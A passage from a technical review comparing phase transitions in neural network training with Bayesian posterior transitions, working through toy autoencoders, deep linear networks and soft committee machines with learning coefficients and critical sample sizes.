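The paper's stated likelihood has a factor of ½ in front of the squared error, but its loss L does not. Both must use the same scale in the free energy formula. If the sampler used the likelihood as stated, the loss gap should be 0.010275 instead of 0.02055, and the same equation gives a crossing at about n = 1,317, about twice the value found by sampling.

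One explanation is that the sampler's code omitted the ½. The result at 600 to 700 seems to support this, but only if the prior supplies nearly all of the constant term, which is doubtful. Each direction in which the loss rises quadratically contributes a Gaussian integral, which adds −½·log 2π to the free energy. The 6-gon has three more such directions than the 5-gon, so these integrals add −2.76 to the difference in their free energies, enough to cancel the prior's +2.75. The curvature of the loss and the size of the 5-gon's flat region contribute further constants.

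For the crossing to fall between 600 and 700, the constant would have to be between about 2.7 and 4.6 without the ½, or between about −3.4 and −2.6 with it. Neither range is obviously wrong, so we can't tell from the sampling result which likelihood the sampler used. Checking the code linked from the web page for Chen and colleagues' paper could settle this.

The factor of ½ corresponds to Gaussian output noise of variance 1, and leaving it out corresponds to a variance of ½. SGD on squared error uses no noise variance, so the training run doesn't determine which value to choose. The choice changes every critical sample size but not which solutions exist. Anyone converting training time into sample size has to choose a variance before looking at the results.

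The sampling establishes that the 6-gon replaces the 5-gon at a moderate sample size. The close agreement with 601 is weaker evidence because it depends on which constants one includes.

### What happened in training

Chen and colleagues ran two sets of SGD experiments, both on 1,000 training examples.

In the first set, they used 30 random seeds and started each run at a 4-gon, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.01 added to the parameters. They trained for 4,500 epochs (225,000 steps) with a batch size of 20 and a learning rate of 0.005. They chose this starting point to see more transitions, but most runs had none. The paper shows one main example and seven other runs with transitions, and four of these eight include the transition from 4⁺ to 5.

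In the second set, they started 400 runs at samples from the posterior at n = 100 and trained them for 5,000 epochs. These runs also spent most of their time on plateaus whose losses match those of the catalogued polygons.

The paper lists these sequences of transitions:

- 4⁺⁺⁻⁻⁻ → 4⁺⁻⁻ → 4⁻
- 4⁺⁻⁻⁻ → 4⁻⁻
- 4⁺⁺⁻⁻ → 4⁺⁻ → 4
- 4⁺⁺⁻ → 4⁺ → 5 → 5⁺

The labels show that in every transition except the last, the network loses one plus and gains one working corner, meaning that a feature whose output was constant gets its own arrow. Each such transition between 4-gons lowers the loss by 1/18 − 1/144, or about 0.0486.

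The same change explains why the estimated LLC rises. A dead corner's arrow and bias can vary widely without affecting any output, so the loss is flat in those directions. A working corner needs a particular length, angle and bias, so each new one leaves the parameters less room to vary without changing the loss. This raises the learning coefficient. In the plotted runs, the estimated LLC jumped at each transition as the loss fell.

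### Looking for the antecedents

Chen and colleagues then asked whether each transition in training has a Bayesian counterpart. They had exact losses for every phase but exact learning coefficients only for the 5-gon, 5⁺-gon and 6-gon. They used LLC estimates for the 4-gons, partly because the loss there is not smooth enough to have a single matrix of second derivatives.

They calculated a critical sample size of about 380 for the transition from 4⁺ to 5. Solving the same equation with their estimates and prior terms gives the other values in this table:

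| Transition in training | Rise in λ | Fall in loss | Critical sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4⁺⁻⁻⁻ → 4⁻⁻ | 0.07 | 0.0486 | 14 |
| 4⁺⁺⁻⁻⁻ → 4⁺⁻⁻ | 0.20 | 0.0486 | 23 |
| 4⁺⁺⁻⁻ → 4⁺⁻ | 0.80 | 0.0486 | 82 |
| 4⁺⁻⁻ → 4⁻ | 0.90 | 0.0486 | 94 |
| 4⁺⁺⁻ → 4⁺ | 1.66 | 0.0486 | 190 |
| 4⁺⁻ → 4 | 1.90 | 0.0486 | 222 |
| 4⁺ → 5 | 1.94 | 0.0354 | about 380 |
| 5 → 5⁺ | 1.5 (exact) | 0.0069 | about 1,590 |

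Chen and colleagues conclude that all of these transitions appear to have antecedents, except for the two with the smallest sample sizes, where the evidence is inconclusive. For those two, the estimated rise in λ is much smaller than its uncertainty, and a formula for large n is of little use at n = 14 or n = 23.

The authors' caution should also apply to rows higher in the table. Seven of the eight critical sample sizes are below 400, where they doubt that the formula describes the posterior well. The eighth is about 1,590. At that size, the 6-gon has more than 100 million times the mass of either the 5-gon or the 5⁺-gon, so sampling could not reveal the transition.

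As a result, in the six-feature network, none of the transitions seen in training is the one that sampling clearly confirmed. The Bayesian antecedents of those training transitions come from calculation alone. The closest sampled counterpart is the transition from the 4-gon to the 5-gon, but it occurs in the five-feature network and starts from a phase with no plus.

The location of the crossing, n = 380, is also very uncertain. It uses a λ gap of 2, which is roughly the difference between the LLC estimates for the 5-gon (7.7) and the 4⁺-gon (5.8). Using the exact value for the 5-gon, which is 7, reduces the gap to 1.24 and moves the crossing to about n = 237. The estimate for the 4⁺-gon has a standard deviation of 1.53, and changing it by one standard deviation in either direction moves the crossing anywhere from about 21 to about 537. Restoring the factor of ½ in the original calculation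 moves the crossing from 380 to about 853. An antecedent exists in all of these cases.

The prior term helps explain why an antecedent is so easy to find. In every transition in the table, the later phase has a longer parameter vector, at least by the paper's minimum values, so the constant favours the earlier phase. This produces a crossing even if λ does not change. For a transition between two 4-gons with equal λ, the free energies would cross at n ≈ 10. This crossing solves the equation but is almost no evidence about a real posterior.

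### Does the order match?

In the three sequences with more than one transition, the critical sample sizes increase in the order of training (23 then 94; 82 then 222; and 190, then 380, then 1,590), as the order claim requires.

The test is weak in the first two sequences. In each, the two steps lower the loss by the same amount, so the order depends only on whether the second step raises λ by more than the first. The estimated rises are 0.20 and 0.90 in the first sequence, and 0.80 and 1.90 in the second. The LLC estimates behind these rises have standard deviations of up to 1.00, so estimation error could reverse the order in at least the first sequence.

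The third sequence is better evidence, since the loss falls by less at each step (0.0486, 0.0354, 0.0069). However, no run plotted separately in the paper goes through all three steps. The main example goes from 4⁺⁺⁻ to 4⁺ to 5, and none of the seven others includes the step from 5 to 5⁺. If the slopes came in random order and the sequences were independent, all three sequences would pass about one time in 24.

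### The transition that training never made

Sampling confirmed a transition from 5 to 6 that never appeared in training. At n = 1,000, the size of the training set, most posterior samples were 6-gons, but the recorded training sequences end at a 5⁺-gon or earlier.

The antecedent hypothesis allows for this missing transition, and Chen and colleagues suggest that the transition may be possible in training but have a low probability per step. But its absence rules out the stronger claim that training in this set-up passes through every phase that dominates the posterior at sample sizes up to the size of its dataset. It also means that a long plateau is not good evidence that the network has reached the solution that dominates the posterior.

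### How the set-up affects the result

Neither set of runs started from an ordinary random initialisation. The first set began near a known critical point, so at least the first plateau in those runs resulted from the design. The second set began at samples from a posterior at small n. Such a posterior favours simple solutions with high loss, so the starting points alone could explain why λ rose.

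The later plateaus are more informative because the runs did not start there. They also match catalogued polygons, which supports the claim that training and the posterior share critical points. The evidence would be stronger if runs started from random weights of several sizes stalled at the same polygons.

A different problem is that some LLC estimates along the training runs are negative, which is impossible for a true learning coefficient at a minimum. The estimate depends on how much the loss rises during sampling, but at high-loss phases the SGLD sampler sometimes left the phase and found lower loss.

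To estimate the λ values used in the search for antecedents, Chen and colleagues reduced the step size by hand for each group of phases. They ran ten chains per phase and discarded any chain in which more than 5% of the samples had a lower loss than the critical point. This removed the negative estimates. For the three phases whose exact coefficients are known, the estimates are 6% to 17% too high. The 5⁺-gon and 6-gon both have a true λ of 8.5, but their estimates are 9.9 and 9.0. The estimates can therefore distinguish a very degenerate 4-gon from a 5-gon, but not two phases whose coefficients differ by less than about 1.

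The escapes also cast doubt on whether the free energy formula applies to the high-loss phases. If a sampler can easily move from a high-loss 4-gon to lower loss, that 4-gon may not be a minimum of any natural region, and its free energy will depend on where we draw the region's boundary. Elliott and colleagues restate the hypothesis for reinforcement learning and describe each plateau as a region around local minima. The 5-gon and 6-gon fit that description better than the high-loss 4-gons, where most of the observed transitions begin.

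### Later work on the same model

Follow-up work has mostly extended the training side of the comparison. One project reproduced the original results, then tracked the loss and the estimated LLC during training at lower levels of sparsity, where several features can be active at once. It compared runs that started at a random 4-gon with runs from an optimal starting point.

*Phase transitions in Stochastic Gradient Descent, from a High-dimensional Data Visualisation Perspective* (2025) uses animated projections to show how the weights of a six-to-two-dimensional autoencoder move during training. The animations could help with classification because they can show changes that a count of corners misses.

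*Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) uses "phase" in another sense. It trains the toy model until the loss converges, then calculates an order parameter from the final weights to see how the trained solution changes with the settings. Training for longer did not change its results. Such a phase diagram describes where training ends under different settings, so it isn't evidence about the stages within a run or the effect of sample size on the posterior.

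## Comparing both sides in deep linear networks

In the toy autoencoder, the search for Bayesian antecedents relied on estimated learning coefficients with large errors. Deep linear networks largely avoid this problem because there are exact formulas for their learning coefficients and training paths. These networks multiply the input by several weight matrices in turn, with no nonlinearity in between. They can compute only linear functions, but their loss still has saddles and plateaus.

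### Learning one direction

With one hidden layer, the network turns an input x into W₂W₁x. We can choose input directions that are uncorrelated in the data. Suppose that each of them affects its own output direction, at right angles to the others. The task then splits into separate modes. In each mode, the input has variance a, the correct output is w times the input, and the network's current output is u times the input. (In this section, w is this target strength, not the full set of parameters.)

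Each mode uses one weight from each layer, c and d, so u = cd. Its share of the loss, taken as half the mean squared error, is a(w − cd)²/2. Gradient flow changes the weights at the rates

dc/dt = a·d·(w − u) and dd/dt = a·c·(w − u).

By the product rule, du/dt = a(c² + d²)(w − u). If c and d start equal, they stay equal, so c² + d² = 2u and

du/dt = 2au(w − u).

The factor u makes learning slow at the start, and the factor w − u makes it slow at the end. A network with a single weight matrix would instead follow du/dt = a(w − u), so it would learn fastest at the start and have no plateau.

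Andrew Saxe and colleagues solved the two-layer equation in 2013. Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, restate the solution for inputs with variance 1. For any variance a and starting value u₀, it is

u(t) = w / (1 + (w/u₀ − 1)·exp(−2awt)).

If u₀ is small, the network reaches half the target strength at about t = log(w/u₀)/(2aw). With a = w = 1 and u₀ = 0.0001, that happens at t = 4.6, and the rise from 10% to 90% of the target takes 2.2 units of time. Starting ten times closer to zero lengthens the plateau by 1.15 but doesn't change how long the rise takes.

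### From saddle to saddle

Each mode is stationary at u = 0 and at u = w, so a network with four modes has 16 combinations of learned and unlearned modes, each corresponding to critical points of the loss. Only the combination with all four modes learned is a minimum, and the other 15 are saddles. Training from very small weights starts near the saddle with no learned modes and adds one mode at a time, beginning with the one with the largest aw. Each addition raises the rank of W₂W₁, the number of independent directions the network uses, by one.

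This description assumes that the weights start balanced (c = d in every mode) and aligned with the modes. Jacot, Ged and colleagues conjectured in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks* (2021) that small random weights lead to the same behaviour. They proved only the first step, that as the initial weights shrink towards zero, the path away from the origin approaches that of a network with one neuron per layer. This holds with probability 1 for two or three weight matrices and at least 1/2 for more. The path follows the largest singular value of the gradient at the origin, which for squared error corresponds to the mode with the largest aw.

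Whether training has stages depends on the size of the initial weights. Jacot and colleagues show that if the variance of the initial weights shrinks more slowly than one over the width of the network, a wide network starts close to a global minimum and far from any saddle, and the loss then falls without plateaus. If the variance shrinks faster, the network starts close to a saddle. So two runs on the same data can differ in whether they have stages, even though the posterior for a chosen prior is the same for both.

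The results above are for gradient flow, which has no noise. Corlouer and colleagues modeled the noise in SGD as a continuous process whose size and direction depend on the current weights. For balanced and aligned weights, they derived a separate stochastic equation for each mode. In their experiments, SGD learned the modes in the same order as gradient descent but took longer to learn each one. The order was also the same in networks that were not exactly balanced or aligned.

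The noise in a mode peaks while the network is learning that mode. In a two-layer network whose labels contain no noise, the variance of the random steps in a mode is proportional to u²(w − u)². This is largest when the mode's strength u is half its target w, and zero once u reaches w, so the final distribution of u is a single point. A posterior given finite data always has some width, so even in this simple network SGD doesn't end up sampling from the posterior.

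### Learning coefficients of linear networks

Statisticians know the two-layer linear network as reduced-rank regression, because the hidden layer limits the rank of the linear map. Miki Aoyagi and Watanabe calculated its learning coefficients in 2005. Drton and Plummer (2013), in *A Bayesian Information Criterion for Singular Models*, report that the coefficients depend on the data only through the rank of the true map. If the input, hidden layer and output all have width d and the true rank is r, the formula simplifies to

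λ = (d + r)(3d − r)/8, plus 1/8 if 3d + r is odd.

The middle column of this table gives the values for d = 4. The last column gives the coefficients for a narrower network with r hidden units, when the true map has rank r.

| True rank r | λ with 4 hidden units | λ with r hidden units |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0 |
| 1 | 7 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 6 |
| 3 | 8 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 8 | 8 |

We can check two values in the middle column by counting the directions in weight space in which the loss rises quadratically, then halving the count. At rank 4, there are 16 such directions, one for each entry of W₂W₁, so λ = 8, although the network has 32 weights. At rank 0, W₂W₁ has to be zero, but each matrix can still have rank 2. Around such a pair, there are 12 such directions, so λ = 6.

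The network with four hidden units is highly degenerate when the true rank is low, because it can implement a simple map in many ways. As the true rank rises from 0 to 4, λ increases by 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. We can't put these increases into the critical sample size formula to predict when the posterior moves from one rank to the next, because those transitions take place on a single dataset, while the middle column describes five different datasets, one for each true rank.

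### Why the formula fails at the saddles

If the true rank is 4, a solution of rank 2 is a saddle of the loss, because the network can lower the loss by starting to learn a third mode. The free energy formula does not cover saddles, so we can't use it with the loss and λ of this solution. Jacot and colleagues note that every local minimum is global in shallow linear networks. So no plateau before the last one meets the formula's conditions.

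Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, likewise define the local learning coefficient and its estimator only at local minima. We can calculate what goes wrong elsewhere. Let g be the strength of the term that pulls the estimator's samples back towards the chosen parameter. Near the origin, the loss of one mode falls in proportion to cd. Let k be the strength of this slope in the sampled distribution, which is the number of data points times the inverse temperature times aw, divided by the noise variance. If g is greater than k, this pair of weights contributes about

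−k²/(g² − k²)

to the estimate. The contribution is always negative (−1/3 if g = 2k). If k is greater than g, the sampler moves away from the saddle until the loss starts to rise again. This is the same kind of failure that gave Chen and colleagues negative estimates at their high-loss polygons.

Estimates of λ need checking even at true minima. Hitchcock and Hoogland tested five samplers against exact values of λ for deep linear networks with up to about 100 million weights. Standard SGLD was accurate only at step sizes where a significant fraction of its runs diverged, and it consistently underestimated λ at the most degenerate minima. A version that rescales its steps using recent gradients was accurate over a wider range of step sizes.

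### Rank phases at finite sample size

Phases of different rank can still exist at finite n. We can define them in at least three ways, which give different critical sample sizes.

One way is to compare networks with different numbers of hidden units. A network with two hidden units cannot start to learn a third mode, so its best solution is a minimum of its own loss. For these networks, the last column of the table gives the complexity of each rank. The first rank adds the most to λ, 3.5, and the next three add 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5.

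Using λ to find an unknown rank is circular, because each network's λ depends on the true rank. To avoid this, Drton and Plummer approximate each network's posterior weight under every true rank it can represent. They then average these weights using the probabilities of the ranks, and solve for probabilities that are consistent with the averages. The older Bayesian information criterion (BIC) always uses half the number of free dimensions as the penalty, and it tends to choose ranks that are too small. Drton and Plummer's method assigns probabilities to ranks at finite n, but it compares separate networks rather than regions of the same one.

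A second way is to follow the posterior mode, the single parameter with the highest posterior density. Suppose every weight has a Gaussian prior with mean zero and variance σ², and the output noise has variance ν. Ignore differences between the sample and the population. Minus the logarithm of the posterior density for one mode is then, up to a constant,

n·a(w − cd)²/(2ν) + (c² + d²)/(2σ²).

For a given positive u = cd, the second term is smallest when c² = d² = u, and it then equals u/σ². Increasing u slightly from zero raises the prior cost at a rate of 1/σ² and lowers the cost of the errors at a rate of naw/ν. The posterior mode therefore leaves zero at

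n = ν/(σ²aw).

Above this value, n₁, the mode is at u = w(1 − n₁/n). For example, with ν = 100, σ² = 1 and aw = 1, the mode leaves zero at n = 100 and reaches half the target at n = 200 and 90% at n = 1,000.

The prior turns the saddle at the origin into a minimum of the negative log posterior when the sample size is below n₁. Above n₁, the origin is a saddle again. Each lower-rank solution is therefore stable over a limited range of sample sizes.

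Weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights, has the same effect during training. In *Exact Phase Transitions in Deep Learning*, Ziyin and Ueda (2022) pointed out that the loss with this penalty is a negative log posterior. For a network with one hidden layer and a single output, they proved that learning begins when the penalty falls below the strength of the relation between input and output, which is aw for a single mode. In *Cascading Through the Hierarchy*, Ladewig, Ersoy and Wiesner (2026) extended this to several outputs, where the rank increases one mode at a time as the penalty weakens, each at its own value of aw. If μ multiplies the sum of squared weights and the error term is the mean squared error, the conversion is μ = ν/(nσ²), so weakening the penalty has the same effect on the posterior mode as adding data.

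These transitions differ in kind from the free-energy crossings in Chen and colleagues' autoencoder. Ladewig and colleagues find that a network with one hidden layer has only one minimum at each penalty strength, apart from equivalent minima related by symmetry. The minimum moves away from zero gradually, so no two phases coexist and exchange dominance. The calculation also uses only the single best point and leaves out the volume around it, which λ measures.

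The third way is to divide the posterior according to u itself. We can call a mode learned once most of the posterior mass lies above half the target strength. This takes volume into account and applies at any n. It can order the two modes compared below differently than the posterior mode does.

### A clock for the posterior mode

The equation for training and the equation for the posterior mode contain the same product, aw. If both weights of a mode start at a very small size α, then u₀ = α² and the network learns the mode at about t = log(1/α)/(aw). The posterior mode leaves zero at n = ν/(σ²aw). Eliminating aw gives

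t = (nσ²/ν)·log(1/α).

This conversion works for every mode at once. It is similar to the one for early stopping in linear regression, with an extra factor for the size of the initial weights. The clock claim therefore holds for the posterior mode of this network in the limit of small initial weights. However, training and the posterior mode agree only on when learning begins. After that, u rises quickly to w in training but slowly in the posterior mode, where it reaches half of w only when n has doubled.

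Correlated inputs are a harder test. Pesme and Flammarion (2023), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Diagonal Linear Networks*, studied networks in which each input has its own pair of weights and all inputs feed one output. They proved that gradient flow started from vanishingly small weights jumps from saddle to saddle, and gave an algorithm that computes the saddles and the jump times. The algorithm resembles one used to fit the lasso, a form of regression that penalises the absolute size of the coefficients.

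The posterior mode of this network is a lasso solution, because the pair of weights most probable under the prior for a coefficient u has a penalty of |u|/σ². We can therefore compare the two paths on an example with two inputs. Pesme and Flammarion show that training visits the coefficients (0, 0), (0.2, 0), (0, 1.6) and (−0.2, 2) in that order. The first coefficient becomes positive, returns to zero, and then becomes negative.

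Input variances of 1 and 0.1 with a covariance of 0.2 reproduce these saddles. With those values, we calculated when each change happens, measuring training in units of t/log(1/α) and the posterior in units of nσ²/ν:

| Change | Training | Posterior mode |
|---|---|---|
| First coefficient switches on | 5 | 5 |
| Second coefficient switches on | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| First coefficient switches off | 6.7 | 8.3 |
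| First coefficient switches on with a negative sign | 23.3 | 25 |

The order is the same on both sides. The times differ slightly because training accumulates the gradient over its whole history, while the posterior mode depends only on the gradient at its current position. With uncorrelated inputs, learning one coefficient doesn't change the gradient of another, so the difference disappears.

The second jump in training is also a difficult case for the antecedent claim. It replaces one active coefficient with another, so the loss falls while the number of active coefficients stays the same. If we measure complexity by that number, only the prior can favor the earlier phase at small n, and it does so here because the new coefficient is eight times as large as the old one.

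### When training and the posterior disagree about order

The agreement breaks down when we ask where the posterior mass is. The following example is our own calculation, not a published result. Mode A has a = 1 and w = 1, so its input varies a lot but has a weak effect. Mode B has a = 0.2 and w = 4, so its input varies less but has a stronger effect. We assume the following:

- The two inputs are uncorrelated, each mode has its own output and its own pair of weights, and there are no other modes.
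- Training is gradient flow without noise or weight decay. All four weights start at 0.01, so u₀ = 0.0001 in both modes.
- In the posterior, all weights have independent Gaussian priors with mean zero and variance σ², and the output noise has variance ν = 100.
- The sample variances and covariances equal those of the population.
- The posterior has learned a mode once it gives a probability of 90% to u being more than half of w.

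The network learns A first because aw is 1 for A and 0.8 for B. The formula gives log(10,000)/2 = 4.6 for A and log(40,000)/1.6 = 6.6 for B. This order is not guaranteed for random weights of this size, since B would tie with A if its two weights started about five times as large as A's.

Learning B completely reduces the loss by more, however. A mode contributes aw²/2 to the loss, which is 0.5 for A and 1.6 for B. The evidence for a fully learned mode grows with n as naw²/(2ν), so it grows 3.2 times as fast for B. A broad prior makes large weights cheap, and the posterior then learns B first. A narrow prior penalises the weights heavily, and the result is again close to the aw rule. Integrating the posterior numerically for two priors gives these sample sizes:

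| Prior variance of each weight | n at which the posterior learns A | n at which it learns B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (broad) | about 780 | about 260 |
| 0.01 (narrow) | about 24,000 | about 27,000 |

The order changes at a prior variance of roughly 0.05. But the posterior mode leaves zero in the order A, B under every prior, because that order depends only on aw. Two testers could therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same posterior, depending on whether they track its mode or its mass.

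The antecedent claim holds here because each mode switches on at some sample size. The order claim fails under the broad prior. Training stalls with only A learned, which leaves a loss of 1.6 above the minimum. Between about n = 260 and n = 780, only B is switched on in the posterior, which leaves a loss of 0.5. So the rank-one plateau in training and the rank-one phase of the posterior are different solutions, which comparing ranks alone would not show.

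One reason to choose the narrow prior is that it can match the initial weights. For example, a variance of 0.0001 matches weights that start at about 0.01. This prior restores the training order, but the posterior then needs about 2 million data points to learn A, which gradient flow learns by t = 4.6.

Many studies of linear networks could not have found this disagreement. Corlouer and colleagues, for example, assume inputs with variance 1 in every direction, so sorting the modes by aw or by aw² gives the same order. A useful test needs inputs with unequal variances and at least one pair of modes that the two rules order differently.

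### Abrupt transitions in deeper networks

With more than one hidden layer, the transitions of the posterior mode become abrupt. Suppose a mode passes through D weights of equal size whose product is u. The prior penalty is D·u^(2/D)/(2σ²), which is proportional to u for D = 2 but rises as u^(2/3) for D = 3, making it infinitely steep at zero. The improvement in fit from a small u is only proportional to u, so for D = 3 a small enough step away from zero adds more penalty than it improves the fit, however many data points there are. Zero therefore remains a local minimum at every n, and the best solution has to jump to a distant value of u.

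Ziyin and Ueda proved that this jump exists for linear networks with a single output and at least two hidden layers. In their experiments, the network with one hidden layer changed continuously at a weight decay of about 0.45, close to the predicted value, and the network with two hidden layers jumped at about 0.15. Ladewig and colleagues found a series of such jumps, one for each mode, in networks with several outputs. Each jump has two critical weight decay strengths, and the network follows one curve as weight decay increases and another as it decreases. These transitions resemble those between the polygons more closely, because two solutions coexist and swap order.

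Depth also changes the order in which the modes switch on. We can use the loss formula that Ladewig and colleagues derived to calculate when the learned solution becomes better than zero. The mode with the largest a·w^(2 − 2/D) switches on first. This quantity is aw with two weight matrices and aw^(4/3) with three, and it approaches aw² in very deep networks.

Training does not change its rule in the same way. In a network with three weight matrices, balanced weights follow du/dt = 3a·u^(4/3)·(w − u). From a small u₀, the time to learn a mode is roughly u₀^(−1/3)/(aw), so the order still depends on aw. For modes A and B, with u₀ = 0.0001, ν = 100 and σ² = 1, the results are as follows:

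| Weight matrices | Training time for A | Training time for B | n at which the posterior mode learns A | n at which it learns B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6 | 6.6 | 100 | 125 |
| 3 | 20.7 | 26.3 | 252 | 198 |

With three matrices, B appears before A even in the posterior mode. Each jumps from zero to half its target strength, B at n = 198 and A at n = 252. Changing the prior variance doesn't change this order, because it multiplies both sample sizes by the same factor. A narrow prior made the posterior match training in the two-layer network, but it cannot do so for the posterior mode here.

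The time scale also has to change with depth. Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, derive how the time to leave the origin depends on the initial size of the weights. This time grows as the logarithm of one over that size in a two-layer network, and as a power of it in deeper networks. Halving the initial weights therefore roughly doubles the length of the first plateau in a three-layer network, but adds only a constant amount of time in a two-layer one.

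Only part of this carries over to networks with ReLU activations. Bantzis and colleagues prove that in the direction that escapes the origin fastest, the deeper layers' weight matrices are close to rank one, but they give an example in which the first layer's matrix has rank two. They conjecture that training then visits saddles of increasing bottleneck rank, which is the smallest number of dimensions through which the network's function can pass. The rank of each weight matrix may therefore be the wrong order parameter for a ReLU network, even if training moves from saddle to saddle.

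## Comparing both sides in soft committee machines

A linear network can learn each direction of the data separately. In a soft committee machine, the hidden units are nonlinear and interchangeable, and training stalls until each unit specializes. Physicists studied both the training and the equilibrium of these networks in the 1990s. *Phase transitions in soft-committee machines* (Biehl, Schlösser and Ahr, 1998) described phase transitions in the equilibrium as the counterparts of the training plateaus and attributed both to the same symmetry, 25 years before Chen and colleagues stated the antecedent hypothesis.

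### The model and its overlaps

A soft committee machine has N inputs, K hidden units and one output. Hidden unit i has a weight vector Jᵢ and computes g(Jᵢ·ξ), where ξ is the input and g is a smooth S-shaped function (here erf(x/√2), unless the text specifies ReLU). The output is the sum of the hidden units' values. Training changes only the vectors Jᵢ.

A second network of the same form, the teacher, supplies the correct answers. Its weight vectors B₁ to B_K have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. The network in training, the student, can therefore reach zero error by copying them.

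If the inputs are random and N is large, the student's average error depends only on how its vectors overlap with the teacher's (Rᵢₙ = Jᵢ·Bₙ) and with each other (Qᵢₖ = Jᵢ·Jₖ). These overlaps serve as order parameters, and for K = 3 there are 15 of them, regardless of the number of weights. In an unspecialized student, all the Rᵢₙ are equal, while in a specialized student, each unit has a large overlap with one teacher unit and a small overlap with the others. Δ is the difference between the large and the small overlap, so Δ = 0 means no specialization.

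### Training time as sample size

In online learning, SGD uses each example only once. After 10,000 steps it has seen 10,000 examples, so we can compare it with the posterior given the same 10,000. This avoids the question of how to count repeated examples, which was a difficulty for the clock claim in ordinary training. Because every example is new, the student cannot memorise a fixed training set, and each step follows the gradient of the population loss on average. Xiong and Saad, in *Noise, Regularizers and Unrealizable Scenarios in On-line Learning From Restricted Training Sets*, study the intermediate case, in which training draws repeatedly from a fixed set whose size is proportional to the number of weights.

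Saad and Solla, in *Dynamics of On-Line Gradient Descent Learning for Multilayer Neural Networks*, derived exact equations for online learning in the limit of large N. Let t be the number of examples divided by N, η the learning rate, xᵢ = Jᵢ·ξ and yₙ = Bₙ·ξ. Let δᵢ be the teacher's output minus the student's, multiplied by the slope g′(xᵢ). Then

dRᵢₙ/dt = η⟨δᵢyₙ⟩

dQᵢₖ/dt = η⟨δᵢxₖ + δₖxᵢ⟩ + η²⟨δᵢδₖ⟩,

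where the angle brackets denote an average over inputs. These averages depend only on the overlaps, and Saad and Solla, in *On-Line Learning in Multilayer Neural Networks*, give them as explicit formulas. The equations contain no randomness, because each example moves the overlaps by an amount of order 1/N and the fluctuations average out.

### The plateau in training

The student starts from small random weights and quickly becomes unspecialized. All its vectors point towards the average of the teacher's vectors, which is the best single direction, and the error stops falling. At small learning rates, this state is a fixed point of the equations, where every overlap between student vectors is 1/(2K − 1) and every overlap with the teacher is 1/√(K(2K − 1)). For K = 3, these are 0.2 and about 0.26, and the error is 0.0203.

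The fixed point is a saddle. If each student unit leans slightly more towards one teacher unit and slightly less towards the others, the lean grows exponentially. Saad and Solla found that at small η it grows by a factor of e whenever t increases by τ/η, where

τ = (π/2K)·(2K − 1)^(1/2)·(2K + 1)^(3/2),

which approaches 2πK for large K. As at other saddles, the loss curve gives no sign of this until the lean is large.

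Three things therefore determine how long the plateau lasts:

- **The starting asymmetry.** For K = 3 and η = 0.1, starting ten times closer to perfect symmetry adds about 500 examples per input. Random weight vectors have overlaps of order 1/√N with the teacher, so the plateau lengthens with the logarithm of N. Saad and Solla's plots start from overlaps of at most 10⁻¹², which random weights would reach only with about 10²⁴ inputs, so their plateaus are much longer than those of a real network.
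- **The learning rate.** Halving a small η doubles the number of examples.
- **The number of hidden units.** At a fixed η, the plateau lengthens roughly in proportion to K. The highest learning rate at which the student can still reach zero error is about 5.4/K, so larger networks also need smaller steps.

The student may also have more units than the teacher. In *Soft Mode in the Dynamics of Over-realizable On-line Learning*, Richert, Worschech and Rosenow (2021) rescaled the outputs so that all the student's units could learn. With a two-unit teacher, the plateau's length was proportional to the number of student units, while its height stayed the same.

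Changing the algorithm can almost eliminate the plateau. Natural gradient descent multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, so that steps have comparable effects on the network's predictions throughout parameter space. Inoue, Park and Okada compared it with ordinary gradient descent for K = 2 in *On-Line Learning Theory of Soft Committee Machines with Correlated Hidden Units*. Near the saddle, ordinary gradient descent increases the angle between the two student vectors at a rate proportional to the angle, so a small angle grows slowly. Natural gradient descent increases it at a rate proportional to one over the angle, so the student moves away from the saddle quickly. With a low enough learning rate, natural gradient descent produced almost no plateau. Making the teacher's vectors more similar greatly lengthened the plateau under ordinary gradient descent but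 didn't create one under natural gradient descent.

*Functional Optimisation of Online Algorithms in Multilayer Neural Networks* (Vicente and Caticha, 1997) derives an update rule that reduces the error as much as possible with each example. In simulations with 5,000 inputs, the rule greatly shortened the plateau by amplifying small differences between the units. It can't be used directly in practice because it requires overlaps with the teacher, which a learner does not know. But the examples that arrive during an ordinary plateau evidently contain enough information to end it much sooner.

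Neither change of algorithm affects the posterior, so a clock that converts examples into Bayesian sample size needs a different rule for each optimizer.

### The transition in the posterior

Biehl and colleagues considered students distributed in proportion to exp(−βPεₜ), where P is the number of examples and εₜ is half the mean squared error on them. This is a Bayesian posterior with output noise of variance 1/β. Their prior is uniform over student vectors with the same length as the teacher's. They divided the outputs by √K, which makes the squared error K times smaller than Saad and Solla's.

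They solved the limit in which β is very small and P is large enough to compensate. In this limit the training error equals the population error ε, and only one combination of P and β matters:

α = βP/(NK).

Here α is the number of examples per weight, multiplied by β. The free energy divided by N is α·K·ε − s, where the entropy s measures how many weight settings have the given overlaps. Unspecialized students are far more numerous but less accurate, so they dominate at small α.

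The kind of transition depends on the number of hidden units, K. For K = 2, Δ is zero up to α ≈ 23.7 and then rises continuously, in proportion to the square root of the distance from that point. For K ≥ 3, the change is abrupt and has three stages. For K = 5, a specialized state first appears as a local minimum of the free energy at α ≈ 44.3 and becomes the global minimum at 46.6. The unspecialized state remains a local minimum until 62.8.

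For very large K, the specialized state appears at α ≈ 61.0, and the posterior favors it above α ≈ 69.1. We calculate from the paper's formulas that, at the second value, Δ jumps from 0 to about 0.75 and the error drops from 0.0150 to about 0.009. The unspecialized state persists until α = 4πK, or P = 4πNK²/β examples. With 100 hidden units, a sampler that starts unspecialized could stay that way until α ≈ 1,257, even though the posterior favors the specialized state from about α = 69.

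Biehl and colleagues checked this with Monte Carlo simulations of small networks with 50 inputs, at β = 0.8. The overlaps formed one group below the transition and two groups above it, for both K = 2 and K = 4.

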